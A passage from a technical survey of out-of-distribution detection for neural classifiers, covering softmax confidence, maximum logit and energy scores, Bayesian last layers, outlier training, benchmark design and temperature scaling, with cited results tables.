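| Radial basis function network | Every class probability approaches 1/K |
| Gaussian distribution over last-layer weights | Confidence stays below a limit under 1, for two classes |
| The same with infinitely many added features | Confidence approaches its minimum |
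| Training on noise or outliers | None |
| Extra class with squared features | The extra class wins in almost every direction |

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples:

z_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Here x_l is a training example, c_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are also close to zero and the softmax gives each class a probability close to 1/K.

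Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example and C the largest total difference between two classes' weights, summed over the examples. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(C / ln(1 + Kε)).

Hein and colleagues used RBF networks to show that a classifier can be uncertain far from its data. With two classes, γ = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough to keep confidence at or below 51%. They called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

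### A distribution over the last layer's weights

A Bayesian approach keeps the ReLU network but treats its weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to bound the confidence of a two-class network. They replace the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predicted probabilities over it. For an input with feature vector h, the result is approximately the two-class softmax of the adjusted margin

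m = |μ · h| / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh).

Far from the data, h and the numerator both grow in proportion to distance. The square root does too, because hᵀΣh grows with the square of the distance, so the ratio levels off. In the worked example with a margin of x, a variance of 1 for the single weight would give confidences of 0.82 at x = 5 and 0.83 at x = 10, and confidence would never exceed about 0.83.

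Even with a limit on confidence, the distant inputs in this example score higher than the familiar input at x = 1, which has a confidence of 0.70, so the limit does not guarantee that familiar inputs rank above distant ones. For detection to work, the weights must be more uncertain in the directions that matter for distant inputs than in those that matter for familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and estimates its covariance from the curvature of the training objective. A weight that the training data determine precisely gets a small variance. With two classes, the method leaves every predicted class unchanged.

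They tested networks on noise multiplied by 100 for two-class tasks and by 2,000 for tasks with more classes. The table shows the multi-class results in percent.

| Trained on | Ordinary, MSP on noise | Ordinary, AUROC | Last-layer Laplace, MSP on noise | Last-layer Laplace, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 10.9 | 17.4 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 98.7 | 11.9 | 27.5 | 99.6 |
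| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 99.9 |

The method worked almost perfectly on three datasets but failed on MNIST. These results matter because the proof does not cover more than two classes. Treating the weights of all layers as uncertain, with a more detailed covariance, raised the AUROC on MNIST to 97.3%. That version took 392.8 seconds to predict the SVHN test set, compared with 2.7 seconds for the ordinary network and 4.3 for the last-layer method. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian partly by rewarding low confidence on uniform noise, so the method has some advantage in their noise tests.

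The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's performance on inputs far from the training data also reveals little about its performance on photographs. Its AUROC was 10.9% on scaled noise but 95.8% on photographs of house numbers. The last-layer method raised the AUROC on house numbers only slightly, to 96.4%.

Temperature scaling left the multi-class results for noise almost as bad as before. In the two-class MNIST task, it raised AUROC from 0.2% to 45.1%, but probably only through rounding, because a temperature cannot change how two-class predictions rank by confidence. The chosen temperature raised average confidence on familiar digits from 99.9% to 100.0%. If most digits and noise images then tied at a confidence of exactly 1, AUROC would move towards 50% without the score becoming more useful.

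A finite limit on confidence can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU features, represented by an equivalent Gaussian process. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the training data instead of the square. As a result, the denominator of the adjusted margin grows faster than the numerator, so the margin shrinks to zero and the network becomes maximally uncertain. The extension can be added to an already trained Bayesian network with little extra computation.

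Hoffmann and Klein used a Bayesian last layer for their Alzheimer's predictions and proved that it makes long-term predictions less overconfident than an ordinary last layer does. They report substantially better long-term predictions, but the test had only 103 observations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Training on real outliers

Outlier Exposure, the method introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, resembles CEDA but uses real images or text as outliers instead of noise. It adds a second cross-entropy loss on the outliers, with equal target probabilities for all classes. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images with the CIFAR images removed. The confidence score was still MSP.

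Fine-tuning in this way raised the average AUROC of MSP from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. On a text classifier for film reviews, it rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. (The FPR95 figures for these experiments are not comparable with those used elsewhere, since they give the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.)

Performance depended heavily on the choice of outliers. Using training images with added Gaussian noise as outliers did not help networks detect new kinds of outliers, consistent with CEDA's failure on CIFAR-100. The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network's average AUPR was 78.5% when its outliers came from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 85.1% when they came from 30, and further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the web images barely reduced performance.

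Wan and colleagues argue that giving every class the same target probability for an outlier discards useful information. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but a uniform target treats both classes alike. Their method, AOE, flattens the network's own prediction for each outlier and uses the result as the target. A temperature between 1 and 10, adjusted during training, controls the flattening. As the temperature approaches infinity, the target becomes uniform, as in ordinary Outlier Exposure.

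The experiments are better evidence for AOE than the mathematical argument, which relies on the margin-based bound mentioned earlier, because raising an upper bound on the confidence gap does not ensure a larger gap. The table gives FPR95, in its usual sense and as a percentage, for the version of AOE that adjusts the temperature and the network together. "Near" sets contain images similar to the training data, and "far" sets contain more obviously different images such as digits and textures, all within the normal pixel range.

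| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary network, MSP | Outlier Exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

AOE improved on Outlier Exposure in every row, though usually by less than three points. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure helped much more with near images than with far ones. This may be because the training outliers and one of the near test sets both came from Tiny ImageNet, though they had no classes in common. On ImageNet-200, training on outliers made little difference, and for far images it lowered AUROC, from 90.1% for the ordinary network to 88.2% with Outlier Exposure and 89.2% with AOE.

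### An extra class that outgrows the others

Another option is to give the network an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on outliers. An ordinary extra class is not guaranteed to have the highest logit far from the training data, because its logit also grows linearly and another class's may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues solve this with PreLoad, which computes the extra logit from the squares of the features, with weights that must be positive. The extra logit then grows quadratically, so it exceeds the others far enough from the training data.

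In the worked example with logits 2x and x, suppose the extra logit is 0.1x². At x = 10 the extra logit is 10 and the leading logit is 20, so the network still assigns its first class a probability close to 1. The two logits tie at x = 20, and at x = 30 the extra logit is 90 and the first is 60. The guarantee therefore holds only for large enough inputs, and the learned weights determine how large they must be.

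Rashid and colleagues tested PreLoad on noise scaled by 10,000 and on noise images moved the same distance in a random direction. Its FPR95 was 0% for networks trained on each of five datasets, compared with 99% to 100% for ordinary networks. Outlier Exposure mostly failed on networks trained from scratch, with an FPR95 of 85% or more in nine of ten tests. The ordinary extra class gave erratic results. Several of its averages over five training runs were 20% with an error of 20 points, as one complete failure and four complete successes would produce.

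The squared features made little difference on realistic images. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 51.1% for the ordinary network, 11.7% for Outlier Exposure, 5.7% for the ordinary extra class and 6.0% for PreLoad. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 77.2%, 60.2%, 27.5% and 25.9%, in the same order. Most of the gain on realistic images therefore comes from training an extra class on outliers, while the squared features protect against high confidence far from the training data.

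A network with an extra class for outliers may also assign unusual-looking images of familiar objects to that class, since a corrupted photograph can resemble an outlier. Rashid and colleagues found that calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images worsened considerably for the ordinary extra class as the corruption became more severe. PreLoad stayed better calibrated when they fine-tuned an existing network, but Outlier Exposure, which has no extra class, was the best calibrated.

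## Why natural out-of-distribution inputs often score lower

MSP usually does much better than chance at detecting ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, which the theorem about distant inputs does not cover. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs of 75% to 99% for softmax confidence across datasets and networks. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only one to five points.

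Ordinary training uses only familiar inputs and does not reward low confidence on anything else, yet natural out-of-distribution inputs often score lower. Pearce and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how the last layer's weights are arranged and what kind of features the earlier layers learn to extract, both of which are by-products of training.

### The arrangement of the last layer

Leaving out the added constant, the last layer computes the logit of class k from its weight vector w_k and the input's feature vector h as

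z_k = w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k,

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. A logit is therefore large when the features are strong and point in the direction of that class's weights.

At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, MSP rejects an unfamiliar input roughly when its features lie closer to a boundary between classes than those of 95% of familiar inputs. A score based on how common features are in the training data can reject the input more easily, because its features only need to be unusual. How often MSP rejects unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on how much of the feature space lies near the boundaries.

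Pearce and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly, with each class's features in a tight cluster along its own weight vector. The cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is then −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, so with three classes the vectors are 120 degrees apart. This leaves a large low-confidence region between the clusters. The trained networks they examined came fairly close to this arrangement, although related classes, such as dog breeds, had weight vectors that pointed in somewhat similar directions.

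To test whether the arrangement matters, they trained a small convolutional network on three MNIST digits and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as OOD inputs. They fixed the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the versions with evenly spread or freely trained last-layer weights had a high AUROC for detecting the clothing images.

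### Weak and unusual features

The arrangement of the weights helps only if unfamiliar inputs land in the low-confidence region. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do because the later layers of a deep network learn to respond to patterns that separate the training classes. An unrelated photograph contains fewer of those patterns, so its feature vector is shorter. The patterns it does contain seldom occur in the combination typical of a known class, so the vector also aligns less closely with any weight vector. They found both differences in the networks they measured.

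They combine the two effects in a simple model. It assumes that the weights are evenly spread and that the features make the same angle with every class except the closest. If each weight vector has length 1, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−m), where m = ‖h‖(cos θ + 1/(K − 1))

and θ is the angle to the closest class. The quantity m is the logit margin. All the rival classes tie in this model, so MSP and the margin rank inputs identically. The table gives some values for ten classes.

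| Length of feature vector | Cosine with closest class | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Weaker features or an unusual combination alone leaves MSP high in this example, but the two together bring it down to 0.70.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the filter idea on random images. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, a format with 2⁸¹ possible images. They then gave a trained network 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random images in this format. The images with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits the network assigned to them. This fits the explanation, but the resemblance is a judgment by eye, and the most confident images do not show how the rest scored.

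This account also explains why diagrams with two input dimensions make the softmax look worse than it is. A network can extract little from two numbers, and the most obvious outlier in such a diagram is a training example with its values scaled up. A natural outlier, such as a photograph of an unknown animal, differs from the training examples in more than scale.

### Missing features rather than new ones

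The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, gives a similar explanation for the maximum logit. Under this hypothesis, the score detects new classes mainly through the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A known object activates many features with positive weights for its class. A new object activates fewer of them, so even its largest logit tends to be low.

Feature counts support this. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, while images of the other four classes activated about six. In another experiment, researchers blurred the object in each photograph to find which features depended on it. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation in how much the maximum logit dropped on images of new classes.

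The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object will make it look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects but left the new ones sharp, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. In a third test, they added 80 other classes to the training of a network with ten known classes from CIFAR-100. The maximum logit over the original ten then detected ten classes the network had never seen with an AUROC of 89%, up from 76%, presumably because the network had learned more specific features.

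A detector of this kind can miss new features when familiar ones are also present. If a photograph contains a familiar dog beside an unknown machine, the dog can supply all the features needed for a high confidence score. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) proposes adding a second score for features that the network does not represent meaningfully. The final anomaly score is a weighted sum of the two, so the detector can flag an input either for lacking familiar features or for containing new ones.

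### Ambiguity and ignorance

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous inputs, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A badly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is an example of the first, and an image of a shirt shown to a digit classifier is an example of the second. Either could produce a probability of 0.5 for each of two digits, which is why many researchers hold that softmax outputs cannot express epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues made a strong version of this claim in 2021.

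Pearce and colleagues reply that a score can capture ignorance to some degree without capturing it fully. A score with no information about ignorance would have an AUROC of 50%, and MSP does far better on standard tests. They also point out that Mukhoti and colleagues concentrated on tasks with many ambiguous inputs, whereas the standard datasets contain few. The two positions are compatible because MSP can separate unfamiliar images from clear familiar ones and still fail to separate them from ambiguous familiar ones.

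To find out why softmax confidence sometimes fails, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. They compared MSP and entropy with a density score, which estimates how common an input's features are in the training data. If the density score caught inputs that entropy missed, they attributed the misses to either extrapolation, where unfamiliar features fall in a high-confidence region, or ambiguous training data. They attributed the density score's remaining errors to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. The first three columns of figures are AUROCs in percent, and the last two are losses in percentage points.

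| Trained on | MSP | Entropy | Density | Loss from extrapolation or ambiguity | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

On average, overlap accounted for a loss of 7.4 points and extrapolation or ambiguity for 4.2. Extrapolation or ambiguity mattered more for the two simplest datasets, and overlap mattered more for the other three. If a better density score could have separated the same features, some of the loss that the table attributes to overlap was due to a weak density score instead. Pearce and colleagues tried hard to tune the score but could not rule this out.

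No score computed from the last layer's features can undo overlap, which makes it a different problem from ambiguity. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, among others, modified networks to make them less likely to give different inputs the same features. Pearce and colleagues favoured using pretraining to learn a wider variety of features. With a pretrained network fine-tuned on datasets of satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants, MSP reached an average AUROC of 99.0% and the density score reached 100.0%. Those five datasets look very different from one another, so the test was probably easy.

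### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

If the filter explanation is right, a network will be confident about an unfamiliar object that has the features separating two known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to separate the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. It classified many obvious dogs as trucks with high confidence, and the scores for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for real trucks. With two classes, a high MSP means a large logit margin, so the margin fails on the same images.

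Training a network to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from trucks, even though the difference is obvious to a person.

Larger networks make similar mistakes. ImageNet has no class for striped patterns as such, yet a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was often very confident about images from the "striped" category of Textures, a dataset of surface patterns. All the scores Li and colleagues computed from the logits performed close to chance on this category.

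*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) contains a proof of how little the scores can change when an input differs only in ways that the last layer ignores. Suppose the features of a familiar and an unfamiliar input differ by at most ε in the directions the classifier mainly uses, and by at most τ in the remaining directions. Let ‖W‖ be the greatest factor by which the last layer's weights can stretch a vector, and η the greatest factor for the remaining directions alone. The energy scores of the two inputs then differ by at most

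‖W‖ε + ητ.

For example, if ‖W‖ = 1, ε = 0.1, η = 0.01 and τ = 10, the energy scores differ by at most 0.2, even though the feature vectors may be 10 apart. A similar limit holds for MSP. The features may still contain the information that would identify the unfamiliar input, but the last layer discards nearly all of it. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot of all methods that use only the logits.

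### What overall activation adds

If unfamiliar inputs activate features weakly, the overall level of the logits helps detect them. The maximum logit and the energy score reflect this level, but MSP does not.

This can matter most when many classes resemble one another. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a husky logits of 12 for husky, 11.5 for a similar breed and 0 for every other class. It gives an unfamiliar object logits of 9 for one class, 3 for another and 0 for the rest.

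| Input | MSP | Logit margin | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.62 | 0.5 | 12 | 12.48 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.89 | 6 | 9 | 9.12 |

MSP and the margin give the unfamiliar object higher confidence than the husky, because another breed's logit is close to the husky's. The maximum logit and the energy score rank the two inputs correctly. The husky's low MSP is reasonable for error detection, since the network may well have confused the two breeds, but it is misleading for out-of-distribution detection, since the husky is a familiar class.

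In a 2019 comparison on ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit had an advantage at large scale. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, trace the use of the energy score to a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, who argued that energy tracks how common an input is and is less prone to overconfidence than the softmax. Ordinary training does not ensure that energy tracks how common an input is, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

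*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 network that classified one image correctly with an MSP of 1.0 and misclassified another with an MSP of 0.998. Their energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08, respectively. The example shows that the softmax can compress large differences in the logits into a tiny range near 1. It doesn't show that energy ranks inputs better, because both scores put these two images in the same order. Both images also come from familiar classes, so the example concerns errors rather than OOD inputs.

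The maximum logit often separates new classes from known ones only modestly better than MSP does. In the experiments on the familiarity hypothesis, a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet was tested on an easy and a hard set of 1,000 new classes each. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 81.8% on the easy set and 73.2% on the hard set, compared with 78.5% and 71.8% for MSP. With six known classes, the gain was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 but 3.0 points on a small subset of ImageNet, so its size does not depend only on the number of known classes.

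### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

If detection depends on features learned for classification, better classifiers should also be better at detecting new classes. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues reported that closed-set accuracy, which is accuracy on the known classes, correlates with how well a classifier detects new ones. They concluded that a well-trained ordinary classifier, with its maximum logit as the score, can match methods designed to detect new classes.

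Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 image networks with nine types of architecture. Among networks with low or medium accuracy on ImageNet, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues' collection of new-class images and one of the two OOD sets tested, the relationship became much weaker above about 75% accuracy, and the pretraining data mattered more.

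Some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which Yang and colleagues took the benchmark's images. Pretraining raised these networks' AUROC sharply, with hardly any change in accuracy. The networks had already learned features for classes that were new only to the final classifier. This is useful if a deployed system will meet the same kinds of objects, but the results are little evidence of how well the networks would detect objects missing from both datasets.

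It therefore makes sense to improve closed-set accuracy first, but accuracy can't replace a direct test of detection, as label smoothing's harm to error detection showed.

### How current benchmarks define the task

Early papers chose their own OOD datasets, which made results hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets up common tests for nearly 40 methods and divides the OOD data into near and far sets.

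| Training data | Near OOD sets | Far OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes in ImageNet-21K. NINCO contains 5,879 images selected by hand. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they showed classes that the network was trained to recognize.

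"Near" means different things in the CIFAR and ImageNet tests. The CIFAR tests divide OOD sets by image content, with photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Poor results on the near ImageNet sets therefore follow partly from the definition, and comparing methods on the same set is more informative.

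The benchmark also uses separate data for tuning and testing a method. Earlier papers often tuned detectors on the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outlier training data and the OOD test data shared some classes, so a method trained on outliers could learn classes that were supposed to be unknown.

Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every dataset. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered versions of its images, improved detection. All the methods performed poorly on a harder version of the task, in which blurred or otherwise altered images of known classes count as familiar. Counting them as familiar is correct when the goal is to detect new classes, but a detector that responds to any unusual appearance will reject many of them.

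### Whether the order of the scores is stable

Li and colleagues provide the broadest direct comparison of the three scores, using 14 networks that classify ImageNet images. The table gives FPR95 in percent for six of them. The ResNets and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the ViTs are Vision Transformers. CLIP and DINOv2 are methods of pretraining on very large image collections. Two column headings in the published results appear to be swapped, so the energy figures below come from the column headed "Entropy". With those figures, the maximum logit's results usually fall between those of MSP and energy, as theory predicts.

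| Network | ImageNet-OOD: MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Textures: MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 | 78.7 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
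| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 34.4 | 33.2 |

On Textures, the maximum logit beat MSP for all 14 networks, often by around ten points. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP was slightly better for most networks, but the maximum logit beat it by more than 11 points for the large DINOv2 network.

The husky example suggests a reason for the reversal. An image of a new object that resembles several known classes can activate many of their features, so the maximum logit and the energy score stay high. The best remaining sign that the object is new may then be that those classes have similar logits, which lowers MSP. A texture is more likely to activate all the features weakly, which favours scores that retain the overall level of the logits. The DINOv2 result would fit this explanation if the model's richer features respond less to objects that merely resemble a known class, but the comparison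 does not test this.

The energy score does not reliably improve on the maximum logit either. It was nearly eight points worse for ConvNeXt V2-L on ImageNet-OOD. Label smoothing may contribute to the gap, since Xia and colleagues found it in the original ConvNeXt's training code.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also found that the best score depended on the network. On MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, energy had the lowest FPR95, followed by the maximum logit, with MSP well behind. On Swin Transformer, the maximum logit did best and energy came second. The paper suggests that using either one logit or all of them is too restrictive, so its method chooses how many of the largest logits to include for each network.

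Another recent score, LogitGap, uses the gap between the largest logit and all the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its FPR95 was 2.26% lower than MSP's in tests on ordinary image classifiers. This gain is small compared with the differences between networks in the table above.

*CORE* found that logit-based scores were the most consistent across architectures, while feature-based scores, such as those that measure distances between features, showed the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. This is some reason to prefer a logit score when no OOD examples are available for testing, but it doesn't show which one to choose. Even with the best result in the table, a third of the OOD images would be mistaken for familiar ones.

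### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix this because the approach itself is mismatched to the task. Softmax scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, whereas OOD detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. The two often coincide, but they can differ in two ways.

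A network can strongly favor one label for an unfamiliar input, as with the dogs classified as trucks, and it can be uncertain about a familiar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, although each has only one official label. Li and colleagues found that confidence was much lower on these photographs than on other familiar images. Separating them from ImageNet-OOD gave an AUROC of only about 60%.

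They also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on Multi-NLI was 96.3%. On pairs from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, no better than accepting inputs at random. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so if BART judged most of those pairs correctly, a monitor for errors should have accepted them. The results on QNLI are more convincing evidence of failure because the task is different: judging whether a sentence answers a question. FPR95 on QNLI was 83% for MSP and 88% for the maximum logit.

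Li and colleagues go through the usual remedies and find that each leaves the mismatch in place.

Combining MSP with a distance between features helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most new-class datasets but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than ten points, because it trains the network to give low confidence on a wide range of inputs. Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar test inputs. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

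Their argument against Bayesian methods is more theoretical. With unlimited familiar data, uncertainty about the weights disappears, so it can no longer help detect unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight that affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This is plausible for a last layer on fixed features, but less so for a whole network, where many settings of the weights may fit the same data.

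Larger networks and more pretraining helped, but only slowly. To estimate how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit for linear methods, and a more flexible classifier might have separated some of those features.

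Modelling the familiar data directly does not remove the problem, because a better model of that data can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. Scoring inputs by their true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives about 92%, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers.

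If the unfamiliar inputs in the same example had mean −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to about 8%, while the true density would still reach 86%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on how common that input is among unfamiliar inputs, which a detector's designer often cannot know in advance. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate this probability directly, but any such method also relies on assumptions about the inputs it will receive. MSP relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs usually lack the features of a single known class. Its results on natural images show that this is often true, although it is false for the dogs and stripes.

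A second reply is that a user who only wants to avoid wrong predictions does not need to detect every shift. For that user, uncertainty about the label is nearly the right thing to measure, except that the softmax assumes one of the known labels applies. Li and colleagues accept part of this point. They recommend first deciding whether a system should handle altered inputs or flag them, and note that designers build networks to ignore many of these alterations.

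Their objection therefore applies most strongly to using these scores alone to find new classes. For that purpose, a high score shows only that the input has features the network associates with a known class, and new objects can have those features too.

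## What temperature scaling changes

The scores compared so far use the logits as the trained network produces them. Temperature scaling, the most common correction after training, divides every logit by one fitted number. It is meant to make the softmax probabilities more accurate, but it can also improve or worsen MSP's ranking of inputs.

### Fitting the temperature

Guo and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2017. They train the network as usual, compute its logits on labelled examples that it did not train on, and find the temperature T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on those examples:

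L(T) = average of −ln(e^(z_y/T) / Σ_k e^(z_k/T)),

where z_y is the logit of the true class. The network's weights stay fixed, and the same T applies to every later input. Using the training examples would not work. A network that classifies all of them correctly can always lower its loss on them by sharpening its probabilities, so the fitted T would fall towards zero.

The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum a search finds is also the global minimum. At the best T, the average logit of the true class over all examples equals the average of each example's mean logit, weighted by its softmax probabilities. An overconfident network puts too much probability on the classes with the largest logits, so the second average is too high, and raising T lowers it.

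The earlier two-class network is right on 90% of held-out inputs and always has a margin of 5, so its confidence is always 99.3%. The loss is lowest when the margin divided by T is 2.2, so the fitted T is about 2.3. Scaling by this T lowers the confidence to 90% and the average loss from 0.51 to 0.33, without changing any predictions.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It slightly raised the ECE of a Reuters news classifier that was already well calibrated, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

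Temperature scaling applies the same T to every input, so if a network is overconfident about birds and underconfident about cars, any T that improves calibration on one worsens it on the other. The procedure also minimises cross-entropy loss rather than ECE, and it can lower the loss while raising ECE. Galil and colleagues applied it to 523 public ImageNet classifiers and found that it sometimes made ECE worse.

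### Which rankings can change

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. It also divides every input's logit margin and maximum logit by the same number, so the order in which each score ranks inputs stays the same.

Temperature scaling cannot change how the margin ranks inputs, but it can change how MSP ranks them when there are three or more classes. With two classes, MSP depends only on the margin, so its ranking stays the same. With three or more, each class other than the top one adds e^(−gap/T) to the denominator of MSP, where the gap is the top logit minus that class's logit. Lowering T shrinks the terms with large gaps by a larger factor than those with small gaps, so the classes closest to the top one gain relative weight.

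Kuboyama's two images show that temperature scaling can change which input has the higher MSP. Their class probabilities were 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for the first and 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 for the second. Setting T to 0.5 is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The first image's MSP becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.1521 + 0.0001), or 0.70, and the second's becomes 0.75.

| T | MSP, first image | MSP, second image |
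|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The confidence ranking of the two images reverses at a temperature of about 0.67. Below that, the first image's one strong rival class gets more probability than the second image's two weaker ones combined.

### The limits at low and high temperature

At temperature T, the log-odds of MSP are −ln(e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) + … + e^(−(z₁ − z_K)/T)). Multiplying them by T does not affect the ranking, and the result always lies between

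m − T ln(K − 1) and m,

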